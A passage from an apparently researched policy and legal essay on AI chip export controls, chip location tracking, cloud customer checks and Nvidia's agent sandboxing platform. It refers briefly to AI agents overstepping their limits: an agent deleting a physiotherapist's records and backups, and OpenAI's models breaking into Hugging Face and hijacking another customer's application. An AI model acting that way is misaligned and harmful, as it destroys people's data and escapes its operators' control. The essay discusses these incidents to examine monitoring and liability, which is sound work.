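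In his carefully worded central denial, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". The legal test is broader than belief. If a company is aware of a high probability that its customer is dishonest, that counts as knowledge, even if the company hopes otherwise.

Senators from both parties criticised Huang. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted to establish "who knew what and when they knew it", and asked whether such companies could be trusted without permanent oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. These records may matter more than anything said at the hearing, because emails and inspection reports can show what staff suspected at the time.

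Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors when he said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang answered, "It was not a lie", and said he had believed Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips and first learned in 2025 that it might be. A denial made before the June 2025 cut-off is much easier to defend than a later one. A later denial could still be literally true, because a suspicion isn't proof, but an investor would probably have wanted to know about the suspicion.

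Warren also questioned whether Nvidia's licence applications had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access. Huang replied that Nvidia had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. An army can use a chip without depending on it, so this argument does not rule out military use.

She also blamed the government for allowing Nvidia to put security at risk. Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards President Trump's ballroom project. About two months later, the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator in China. The timing doesn't prove a bargain. A seller breaks no export law by making a sale the government permits, so the officials who approved the sales share responsibility for chips that reach China lawfully.

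The Democrat Ruben Gallego told Huang, "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high." Whether this moral judgement is fair depends on what Nvidia knew. The accusation has some merit, though, because a chip designer earns the same money whether the final owner is a hospital in Ohio or a smuggler's client. Without legal duties, the designer has little financial reason to check closely who that owner is.

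### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House in 2025, would oblige sellers to check more closely where advanced AI chips are. An early text, the House discussion draft *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year after the law's passage to require a way of verifying every covered chip's location before the chip is exported, and before a foreign owner sends it to another country or transfers it within one.

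The draft's other main duty concerns what happens after the sale. A company with an export licence or similar authorisation would have to report promptly if it obtained credible information that:

- a chip was somewhere other than the approved location;
- someone other than the approved user had it;
- or somebody had tampered with it, for example to fake its location.

A seller that discovers a customer's smuggling must stop helping but usually has no general duty to tell the government. The reporting duty would require licence holders to report credible information that chips have gone missing. In Megaspeed's case, unopened boxes probably wouldn't meet that standard by themselves, but a count that came up 200 chips short would. Sales to some countries need no licence, however, so the duty may not cover them.

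The draft covers chips marketed for AI data centres and the computers that contain them. It exempts manufacturers such as TSMC unless they also design the chips, so the main burden would fall on chip designers and exporters. It also specifies that the Commerce Department need not require new tracking hardware, a kill switch or a feature that limits where a chip works.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Law, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The revised bill would require a reliable way to check "whether the product has been illegally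 diverted", as far as practicable. This is easier to meet than a requirement for an exact location, since a company may only have to show that a chip isn't in a forbidden country.

By November, members of Congress were negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills on the day of Huang's hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of December 6, 2026, the negotiators hadn't released a final text, and the act was not law.

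### How to find a chip

Under the House texts, the Commerce Department could accept several methods of location verification:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An auditor visits the data centre and counts the chips | Costly; a dishonest owner with advance notice can borrow chips or set up dummies |
| Company attestation | An American company that controls the chips certifies that they are all accounted for | Depends on the company's records and honesty |
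| Signal-based check | A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply | Gives only a rough location, and says nothing about the user |

The signal-based method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a signal from a server in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply travel faster. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key with which the chip signs its replies and put a machine in Singapore to answer in its place.

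CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the data centres just across the water in Malaysia.

CSET's researchers judged five types of methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-based checks met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based checks did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results. A slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or a badly configured network, so someone has to check in person.

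In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro allegations suggest that the criticism is right. Rehman also objects to the bill's deadlines. The 2025 draft gave the Commerce Department up to two years to study improvements and another two to require them, by which time data centres might already have replaced many of the chips.

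### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has an optional tracking product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 for customers to monitor their chips. The software uses server information and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results in BIS audits.

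On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool. It gave no start date and didn't say which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It also created the post of chief compliance officer and promised to keep inspecting customers' sites.

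Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Smugglers are unlikely to install it voluntarily. But if every lawful buyer has to run it, Nvidia has reason to ask about any chip that never reports or stops reporting a month after delivery. Signed reports make the data hard to fake, but they work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older chips are harder to check. Even with the newer chips, well-resourced smugglers might be able to fake a permitted location.

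### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

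Foster, who wants the bill to pass, said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But Foster's account is plausible, because Nvidia announced such a tool and then decided to require it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based verification is "technically feasible to develop", and reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

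The two sides may mean different things by "feasible". It is clearly possible to get an honest customer's chip to respond to a signal, but it is much harder to get reliable responses from hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries when some owners are trying to cheat, and nobody has shown that it works. The trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this is circular, since companies won't deploy it globally until they have to. A law could avoid this problem by starting with new chips in the countries where smuggling is most common, and by treating a failed check as a reason to investigate rather than proof of guilt.

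Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced accelerator to have a valid licence before it could connect. A tool for finding chips could then also stop them from working, which would raise the same worry as the kill switch in the Ubiquiti lawsuit, that a mistake or a hacker could disable lawful machines.

### Where a chip is and what it does

Apart from a few questions about intended use, such as weapons work, all these duties concern where a chip is and who has it. None of them would have helped the physiotherapist. The chips that ran the bookkeepers' agent were presumably in a lawful data centre with a lawful owner, and would have passed every location check while the agent deleted her records. OpenAI's models could likewise break into Hugging Face from chips that were where they should have been.

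A chip's location can also mislead when it's correct. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of an accelerator in Singapore, which would send the same signal whether it was serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

A chip designer could learn more than location. Accelerators already record their temperature and power use, and a customer can agree to share these records. Thousands of chips running near full power for weeks are probably training a model, while use that rises every morning and falls at night suggests people are sending requests. An agent that works all night might stand out a little. But deleting a medical file uses about the same power as deleting a duplicate invoice, so Nvidia would have to read the commands or the data to tell them apart.

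The privacy objection to that is very strong, because Nvidia could see hospital records, legal advice and the unreleased products of companies that compete with its own investments. The physiotherapist's patients never agreed to let the bookkeepers see their records, and a chip company in California could then see them too. Some recent accelerators can encrypt a customer's work so that even the data centre's owner can't read it, and requiring the chip designer to watch would defeat the purpose of that protection.

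The other problem is security, because anyone who stole Nvidia's passwords could also use a channel that lets Nvidia inspect a million chips. Even a government register of chip locations, which the 2025 draft would allow, would show foreign spies where their rivals' computing power is. Foreign customers might also stop trusting American hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had none and shouldn't have any.

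These objections are much weaker against a simple location check, since a data centre's address is seldom secret and a timed reply contains nothing about the work the chip is doing. They are a good reason to limit any tracking duty on chip designers to such a check. The company that rents out an accelerator already knows which account is using it, and can find out who is behind that account without reading the chip's memory.

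## Cloud operators and the duty to know their customers

A platform operator bills its customers every month and can usually cut one off within minutes, whereas a chip designer may never learn who ended up with a chip. Legislators and officials have therefore tried several times to make cloud companies find out who their customers are and what they are running. Most of these efforts target China or the training of very large models, so they do little for someone like the physiotherapist.

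### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies already record a good deal about their customers without reading the customers' data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what those records could reveal, based on privacy policies and six interviews with such companies.

| Information | Examples | What it can reveal | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
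| Identity and payment | Name, bank card, internet address | Who claims to be renting | Often, with false details |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power and network traffic | Electricity use, data passing between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Partly, but the job runs more slowly |
| Chip activity | How busy the chips and their memory are | Whether a model is training or answering requests | Partly, but the job runs more slowly |
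| Code and data | The model, the instructions, the files | What the job is for | Operators don't normally look |

A large training run uses power steadily. Its network traffic is also distinctive, because the accelerators exchange a lot of data with one another but little with the internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one test, it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs vary more.

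Even 95% accuracy would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of an operator's 10,000 jobs are unreported training runs and the software misjudges one job in twenty. It would catch 19 of the runs but also flag 499 other jobs, so someone would have to investigate each flagged job before reporting a customer to the government.

Customer records are less useful for agents. A company that rents accelerators to the agent's vendor knows the vendor, but not the bookkeepers. The operator that stores the files knows the name on the account, which may still be that of the retired web designer. Neither has reason to know about the physiotherapist. However, the storage operator's own software carries out the deletion, so the operator can detect, without opening any files, that somebody is removing thousands of them and all their backups at three in the morning.

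### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines have to check passengers' identities. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to help enforce AI rules in a similar way, through four roles:

- **Securers** protect models and data from theft. Good existing precautions probably stop opportunistic intruders, but not hackers working for a government.
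- **Record keepers** keep basic information about who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace a model's developer after an incident.
- **Verifiers** check customers' identities and compare what customers say they are doing with the operator's records.
- **Enforcers** limit or cut off computing for customers who break the rules.

The proposal would apply only to customers with enough computing power to develop or run the most advanced models. Operators would keep most of the records to themselves and could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

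A cloud operator can easily close a customer's account, but switching off one model is much harder because the operator would need to look at the customer's code or data to know which model is running. Some recent processors have a protected area that might allow a customer to prove one fact, such as that it ran a safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

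The proposal also asks some companies to oversee AI work in which they have a financial stake. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, Amazon has one in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such companies have an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports. Without safeguards, oversight would be weakest for the most important customers. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and perhaps licences for the cloud companies themselves.

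### Two attempts in 2024

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule would also have required them to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). It would have allowed the commerce secretary to ban or restrict customers from certain countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024).

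The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to the secretary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models, even those unrelated to hacking. Critics of the wider identity checks thought the checks would do little against cyberattacks while harming customers' privacy and American companies' competitiveness. Their doubt about preventing cyberattacks is plausible, since a competent hacker can use a stolen identity or break into an honest customer's account.

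The department appears never to have issued a final version. The proposal relied on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Joe Biden's order on AI, when he returned to office in January 2025. The other, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term in 2021, concerned the identity checks, so the department might still be able to revive that part.

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. It gave duties to operators of very large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. At first, that mainly meant a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

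- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat the checks before each further use on that scale;
- record the internet addresses and times of access, and keep records of its checks for seven years;
- and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

The shutdown duty comes closest to dealing with agents, because it covered running a model as well as training one. But the bill required only that operators be able to shut a customer down, and didn't specify when they should do it. An operator could have complied and still lost days deciding whether to act.

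Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. These are good reasons to doubt that the bill would have controlled agents, but weaker reasons to reject its cluster duties, since California could have regulated large clusters and written other rules for risky uses. The state's later AI safety law, SB 53, left out the cluster duties.

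### Renting chips that China cannot buy

Federal officials have since concentrated on China's access to chips. For many years, BIS did not consider renting out computing to be an export, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced accelerator could therefore often rent one in Malaysia.

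A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of an official measure of processing power, or about 760 Nvidia H100 accelerators. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two buildings that function as one.

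Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Overseas data centres with customers from these countries must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The licence requirement applies to the movement of chips, not to the rental itself, so it doesn't seem to cover an American data centre that rents out chips that never left the country. Three bills in Congress deal more directly with cloud services:

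| Bill | What it would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations | Passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026; not law |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate version | Extend export controls to remote access through cloud infrastructure | Introduced on December 17, 2025; not law |
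| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department | Introduced in the House on June 26, 2026; not law |

The House passed its version of the Remote Access Security Act (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), which then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Senator McCormick's office announced the Senate version in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The think tank IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The third bill's sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, presented it as a way to stop China from renting what it can't buy, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Like the liability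 bills, all three will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

These measures require cloud companies to know more about their customers than the Chip Security Act would, since that bill mainly concerns where chips are. But they still focus on which country a customer comes from. A local bookkeeping firm would pass that check, however carelessly it used its agent. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with dangerous behaviour, but it would cover a cloud company only if the company itself offered a large model.

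### Why an always-on agent would go unnoticed

If the bookkeepers' agent had an accelerator to itself and ran it constantly at 300 trillion operations a second, it would need more than 10,000 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047. The agent would actually share the accelerator with many other customers and spend much of its time waiting for files, so an operator looking for large training runs would have no reason to notice it.

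The model behind the agent may well have crossed the threshold during training, but that happened months earlier, under the developer's account and perhaps in another country. Checks at that stage might show that the model tends to delete data too freely, but not that somebody will later give it access to a physiotherapist's records.

Researchers disagree about how useful such thresholds are even for models. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because smaller models keep improving. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Their defence works reasonably well for developers, since few companies can afford training runs above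 the thresholds, but it doesn't help with deployers, because an agent's danger depends largely on its permissions and on whether anyone supervises it.

Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they suggested that future rules for deployed systems could consider a system's access to the outside world and its ability to act with little supervision. But an operator can't learn much about supervision from bills and power readings. It would have to ask the customer, and the bookkeepers might not know that their approval setting mattered.

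Identity checks would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because OpenAI would pass any reasonable check. When its agents took over another customer's application on Modal, investigators using Modal's records would have found that innocent customer first.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines a more suitable approach that uses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and discusses the part cloud companies could play. If each request carried an identifier, the storage operator would know that the deletion request came from an AI agent and which company to contact about it. The operator could then keep the deleted files for 30 days, which would require some extra storage. A criminal could omit the identifier, but the bookkeepers had no reason to hide that they were using an agent.

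### What cloud contracts settle

Cloud contracts already place most of the responsibility on customers. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement makes customers "responsible for all activities that occur under your account", even unauthorised ones, unless Amazon's own breach of the agreement caused them. That covers an AI agent left running overnight. Amazon also expects customers to configure its services properly and back up their data. Google Cloud's standard terms require customers to ensure that their users follow the rules and to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use.

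Amazon and Google can both suspend a customer immediately. Amazon may do so if the customer's use is a security risk to its services "or any third party", and Google may if the use "could adversely impact the Services" or other customers. Neither company's contract requires it to suspend anyone. If a hospital reports that a rented server is attacking it, the hospital can't sue under the attacker's contract to have the server switched off.

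An operator has good reason to be careful about suspending accounts. In May 2024, Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Members could not access their pension accounts online for about a week. Backups with another company helped UniSuper recover. A suspension based on a false alarm could do similar damage to a clinic that runs its appointment system in the cloud.

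The contracts also cover lawsuits by outsiders. Amazon's customers agree to "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" the company against claims about their use of its services, which means paying its legal costs and any damages. Google's terms are narrower and mainly cover claims about the customer's own material or about use that breaks Google's rules, so the bookkeepers could argue that an honest mistake in tidying up files broke no rule.

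These terms don't bind the physiotherapist, who never agreed to them. Amazon, for example, limits most of its liability to a customer to the amount that customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the bookkeepers pay $20 a month for storage on similar terms, they could recover at most $240 for their own losses, but that limit would not apply to a negligence claim by the physiotherapist.

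The indemnity matters only after she has won. If a court orders the operator to pay her $30,000, the operator has to pay first and can then demand the money from the bookkeepers. If they are bankrupt, the operator bears the loss. American courts are also often reluctant to make a customer pay for a supplier's own carelessness unless the contract clearly requires it.

Even so, the contract could be useful evidence in her case. The operator could cite the backup clause to show that it had reasonably left backups to its customers. She could answer that the suspension clause shows how much control the operator had kept. Her answer would be more convincing if the operator had ignored a warning than if the only sign of trouble was a large deletion at night.

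### Privacy, relocation and private machines

Checking customers means collecting information about them, which is a modest problem when the customers are a few large companies training advanced models. Heim and colleagues rely on that to justify their proposal. The problem becomes serious if operators have to watch everyone who runs an agent, since those customers include doctors, lawyers and journalists. Governments may also demand the records for other purposes. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to obtain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when asked.

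A duty to delay large deletions would intrude much less than a duty to monitor agents. The operator's software could count the files, hold them for 30 days and keep no further record. The operator wouldn't need to know what the files contained or why the bookkeepers wanted them deleted.

Customers might also move to operators with weaker rules. To reduce this risk, Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their cloud companies. This could work for training runs, because few data centres have tens of thousands of advanced accelerators. It would be much less effective for agents, since anyone can rent a small server in almost any country.

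However, the bookkeepers weren't trying to avoid any rules. They would probably stay with a familiar service that kept deleted files for a month, as long as it was cheap and convenient. A safeguard can protect people from careless customers even if determined criminals go elsewhere.

These rules are hardest to apply to an agent on a privately owned machine. A business can download a free model and run it on its own computer, where no cloud company can check the business's identity or suspend its account. Heim and colleagues would apply their rules to large companies that use their own data centres, but not to a computer in a small office.

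But an agent on a private machine often has to use somebody else's service to do anything important. If the bookkeepers had run their agent on an office computer, it would still have needed the storage operator's service to delete the physiotherapist's files, and the operator could still have kept them for 30 days. If the files had also been on the bookkeepers' own computer, no outside company could have stopped the deletion.

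## Nvidia's safety platform for agents

On September 28, 2026, Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, software and hardware meant to confine AI agents and quarantine those that exceed their limits. In principle, such software from a chip designer could have limited the agent even on the bookkeepers' own computer.

In its launch post, Nvidia (2026) argued that the recent break-ins by AI labs' agents had shown that existing controls were insufficient. It compared agents with web pages in the 1990s, which could infect a visitor's computer. Nvidia wrote that browsers made the web safer by isolating each page, and that "requiring that web developers promise to be good" would not have worked. It wants to isolate agents in the same way.

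### What the platform includes

The platform has two parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor program outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests against the customer's rules. It also holds the real passwords, so the agent never has them, according to the product page for Nvidia's *OpenShell*. Sentry watches the agent from a separate chip, the BlueField-4, outside the agent's software environment. Nvidia says Sentry can stop or quarantine an agent within milliseconds, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

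| | OpenShell | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Free, open-source software | An optional hardware layer |
| Does it need Nvidia hardware? | No, though Nvidia has optimised it for its Vera processor | Yes, a BlueField-4 |
| Who sets the limits? | The customer | The customer, through its policies |
| Does it protect a customer who does nothing? | No | No |

Nvidia advertises that OpenShell can "deny access by default", meaning that an agent inside OpenShell can reach only what the customer has allowed. An agent that runs outside OpenShell gets no protection from it. According to Nvidia (2026), Microsoft, Canonical and Red Hat were already building OpenShell into their operating systems in June. If one of them turned it on for every agent, it would protect that system's users even if they had never heard of OpenShell.

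The customer decides in advance when to stop an agent by writing policies, which the software then applies automatically. People can still take part. For example, Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its messaging service, Slack, so that users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. Nvidia's staff have no role in these decisions. However, as Abinaya (2026) explained in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*, the platform also looks for suspicious or unexpected behaviour. Somebody has to define what counts as suspicious, and if Nvidia or a security company does so, the customer is no longer making the whole decision.

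A policy that let the agent delete only files the bookkeepers had created would have saved the physiotherapist's records. But a firm that didn't look inside the account before giving the agent access is unlikely to write such a policy, so the company that sold the agent would have to write it. OpenShell includes a tool that uses formal logic to check whether an agent's permissions stay within the operator's boundary. If the bookkeepers had drawn that boundary around the whole account, the tool would have correctly reported that deleting her records was allowed.

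### Adoption and evidence

More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft and SAP. On December 1, Nvidia named Databricks, EY, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among the companies that have adopted OpenShell. These lists don't show how many agents run inside OpenShell or how many customers have added Sentry.

No outside body seems to have published a test of the platform. The claim about milliseconds is Nvidia's own, and the company repeated it in October (Nvidia, 2026). The headline of an article by Kobie (2026), *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, refers to the July break-in. The platform could plausibly have stopped that attack, since OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face over the internet and the platform can restrict network access. But OpenAI would have had to install the platform and choose the right limits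 for a test in which the models were supposed to hack.

Nvidia's safety system for robots has had more outside scrutiny than its agent platform. Nvidia says certification bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions recognise the robot system's inspection lab as part of their certification process. The agent platform seems to have no equivalent yet.

Testing will matter more if the software spreads. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in another Nvidia tool. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, points out that such a flaw puts the whole industry at risk when Nvidia's code runs beneath nearly every AI workload. Kerravala does not oppose the company and had been urging it to say more about its role in security.

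### Undertaking to protect other people

After the Tempe crash, Nvidia could point out that Uber was using its own driving software. A company that sells a product for stopping agents will find it harder to argue that it can't control their behaviour. But being able to prevent harm doesn't by itself create a legal duty to do so. American law generally doesn't require people to help a stranger in danger unless they created the danger.

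The legal position changes once someone starts to provide protection. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark, and the cargo on its barge was ruined. The Supreme Court said the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep it working.

Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which many states follow, sets out the general rule. A company can be liable to an outsider if:

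1. it undertakes, for payment or for free, to provide a service to someone else;
2. it should recognise that the service is necessary to protect the outsider or the outsider's property;
3. it fails to take reasonable care, and physical harm results;
4. and its carelessness increased the risk, or it had taken over a duty that its customer owed the outsider, or the harm happened because the customer or the outsider relied on the service.

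The third condition is a problem for the physiotherapist. Physical harm includes damage to property, but courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as property of that kind.

Nvidia could also dispute the first condition, because the rule covers services and Nvidia mostly supplies products that customers run themselves. Even if a court applied the rule, Nvidia would be responsible only for what it had undertaken to do. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicones for the implants' maker. California's highest court ruled for Dow Chemical because that research didn't amount to an undertaking to protect the women. Similarly, Nvidia offers to enforce the limits customers set, which is a much smaller promise than making their agents safe.

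### A hospital that uses an agent

Suppose a hospital has an agent tidy its medication records overnight. The agent is supposed to change only the records of discharged patients, but one night it changes the dose of a patient still on the ward, and she is seriously injured.

If the hospital never enabled the platform, she has almost no claim against Nvidia under section 324A, since Nvidia provided no service and nobody relied on one. She could argue instead that a chip sold without the safeguard is defective. *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), from New York's highest court, suggests how a court would treat that argument. A bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm because neighbours complained about noise, and a reversing bus then hit one of its drivers. The court ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a seller can leave such a choice to the buyer if the buyer knows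 the product and the option well, the product is reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses, and the buyer is able to weigh the risks of its own use.

A hospital with its own computer specialists would probably meet these conditions, but the four bookkeepers wouldn't. However, the bookkeepers rent computing rather than buy chips, and they can't add a BlueField-4 to somebody else's server. The buyer who declines Sentry will therefore usually be a platform operator, which is highly expert. The injured patient would have a better case against the hospital, which gave an agent unsupervised access to medication records and didn't use a free safeguard.

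Suppose next that the hospital installed OpenShell but wrote a policy that let the agent change every record. Nvidia would be in much the same position as Toshiba was when the aluminium plant wired its controller badly, because the software enforced the policy correctly. Nvidia would be more exposed to liability if the hospital had copied the faulty policy from Nvidia's own instructions. If Nvidia's engineers had written the policy for the hospital, that would be a service in the ordinary sense, and the first condition would be easy to prove.

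Nvidia's risk is greatest if the hospital's policy was right and the platform failed to enforce it. If a nurse used to check the changes every morning and the hospital ended those checks when it installed Sentry, the patient can argue that she was injured because the hospital relied on Nvidia. The other two routes in the fourth condition would probably fail. Courts usually ask whether the service made things worse than having no service, and a safety monitor that misses a problem generally doesn't. Nvidia also didn't take over the hospital's duty to its patients, since it left the policies to the hospital.

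The patient must still prove carelessness, because section 324A doesn't require anyone to guarantee that a safeguard will work. A failure nobody could have foreseen wouldn't be enough. It would be different if two other hospitals had reported the same fault in May and Nvidia hadn't told anyone by August. Nvidia publishes OpenShell under Apache, a standard open-source licence that excludes most liability to users, but the patient never accepted it. She could also sue over a defective product, which might be simpler because Sentry combines a chip with Nvidia's own software.

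### Two readings of the launch

The launch could mean that chip designers are starting to accept some responsibility for agents. Abinaya reports that Nvidia said AI labs, businesses, developers, cloud companies and hardware vendors must each help secure them. Arm said nothing like that when it launched the AGI CPU. Nvidia also gives OpenShell away and lets it run on Arm and Intel hardware, so customers can use it without buying an Nvidia chip.

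A more sceptical reading is that Nvidia has found another product to sell and left responsibility with its customers. Sentry needs an Nvidia chip. Nvidia explained in a post about OpenShell that organisations define and monitor the policies themselves, and the Apache licence makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the software. The launch came in the same month that Huang pointed to the labs' own liability for rogue agents. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, published before the launch, notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents run unmodified inside OpenShell. If businesses adopt OpenShell widely, Nvidia will control the boundary around its competitors' models.

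I think the sceptical reading is right about liability but too harsh about prevention. Nvidia hasn't promised to compensate anyone harmed by a badly supervised agent, and it could drop the platform next year. But it has put real engineering into a problem it could have left to the labs, and making money from a safeguard doesn't make the safeguard worse. A warranty covering people harmed by its customers' agents would be much stronger evidence that Nvidia accepts responsibility.

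Leaving the policies to customers makes sense in that a hospital, unlike Nvidia, knows which records an agent should access. But customers can't write policies for agents they don't know they are running, and Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Tech Wire Asia (2026) that many organisations lack a complete inventory of their agents.

### Should the safeguard be compulsory?

The best argument for making the protection compulsory is that the people who need it can't choose it. The physiotherapist could not have turned on OpenShell in the bookkeepers' account. Nvidia's comparison with browsers supports this, because browsers isolate web pages without asking visitors to install anything or write a policy.

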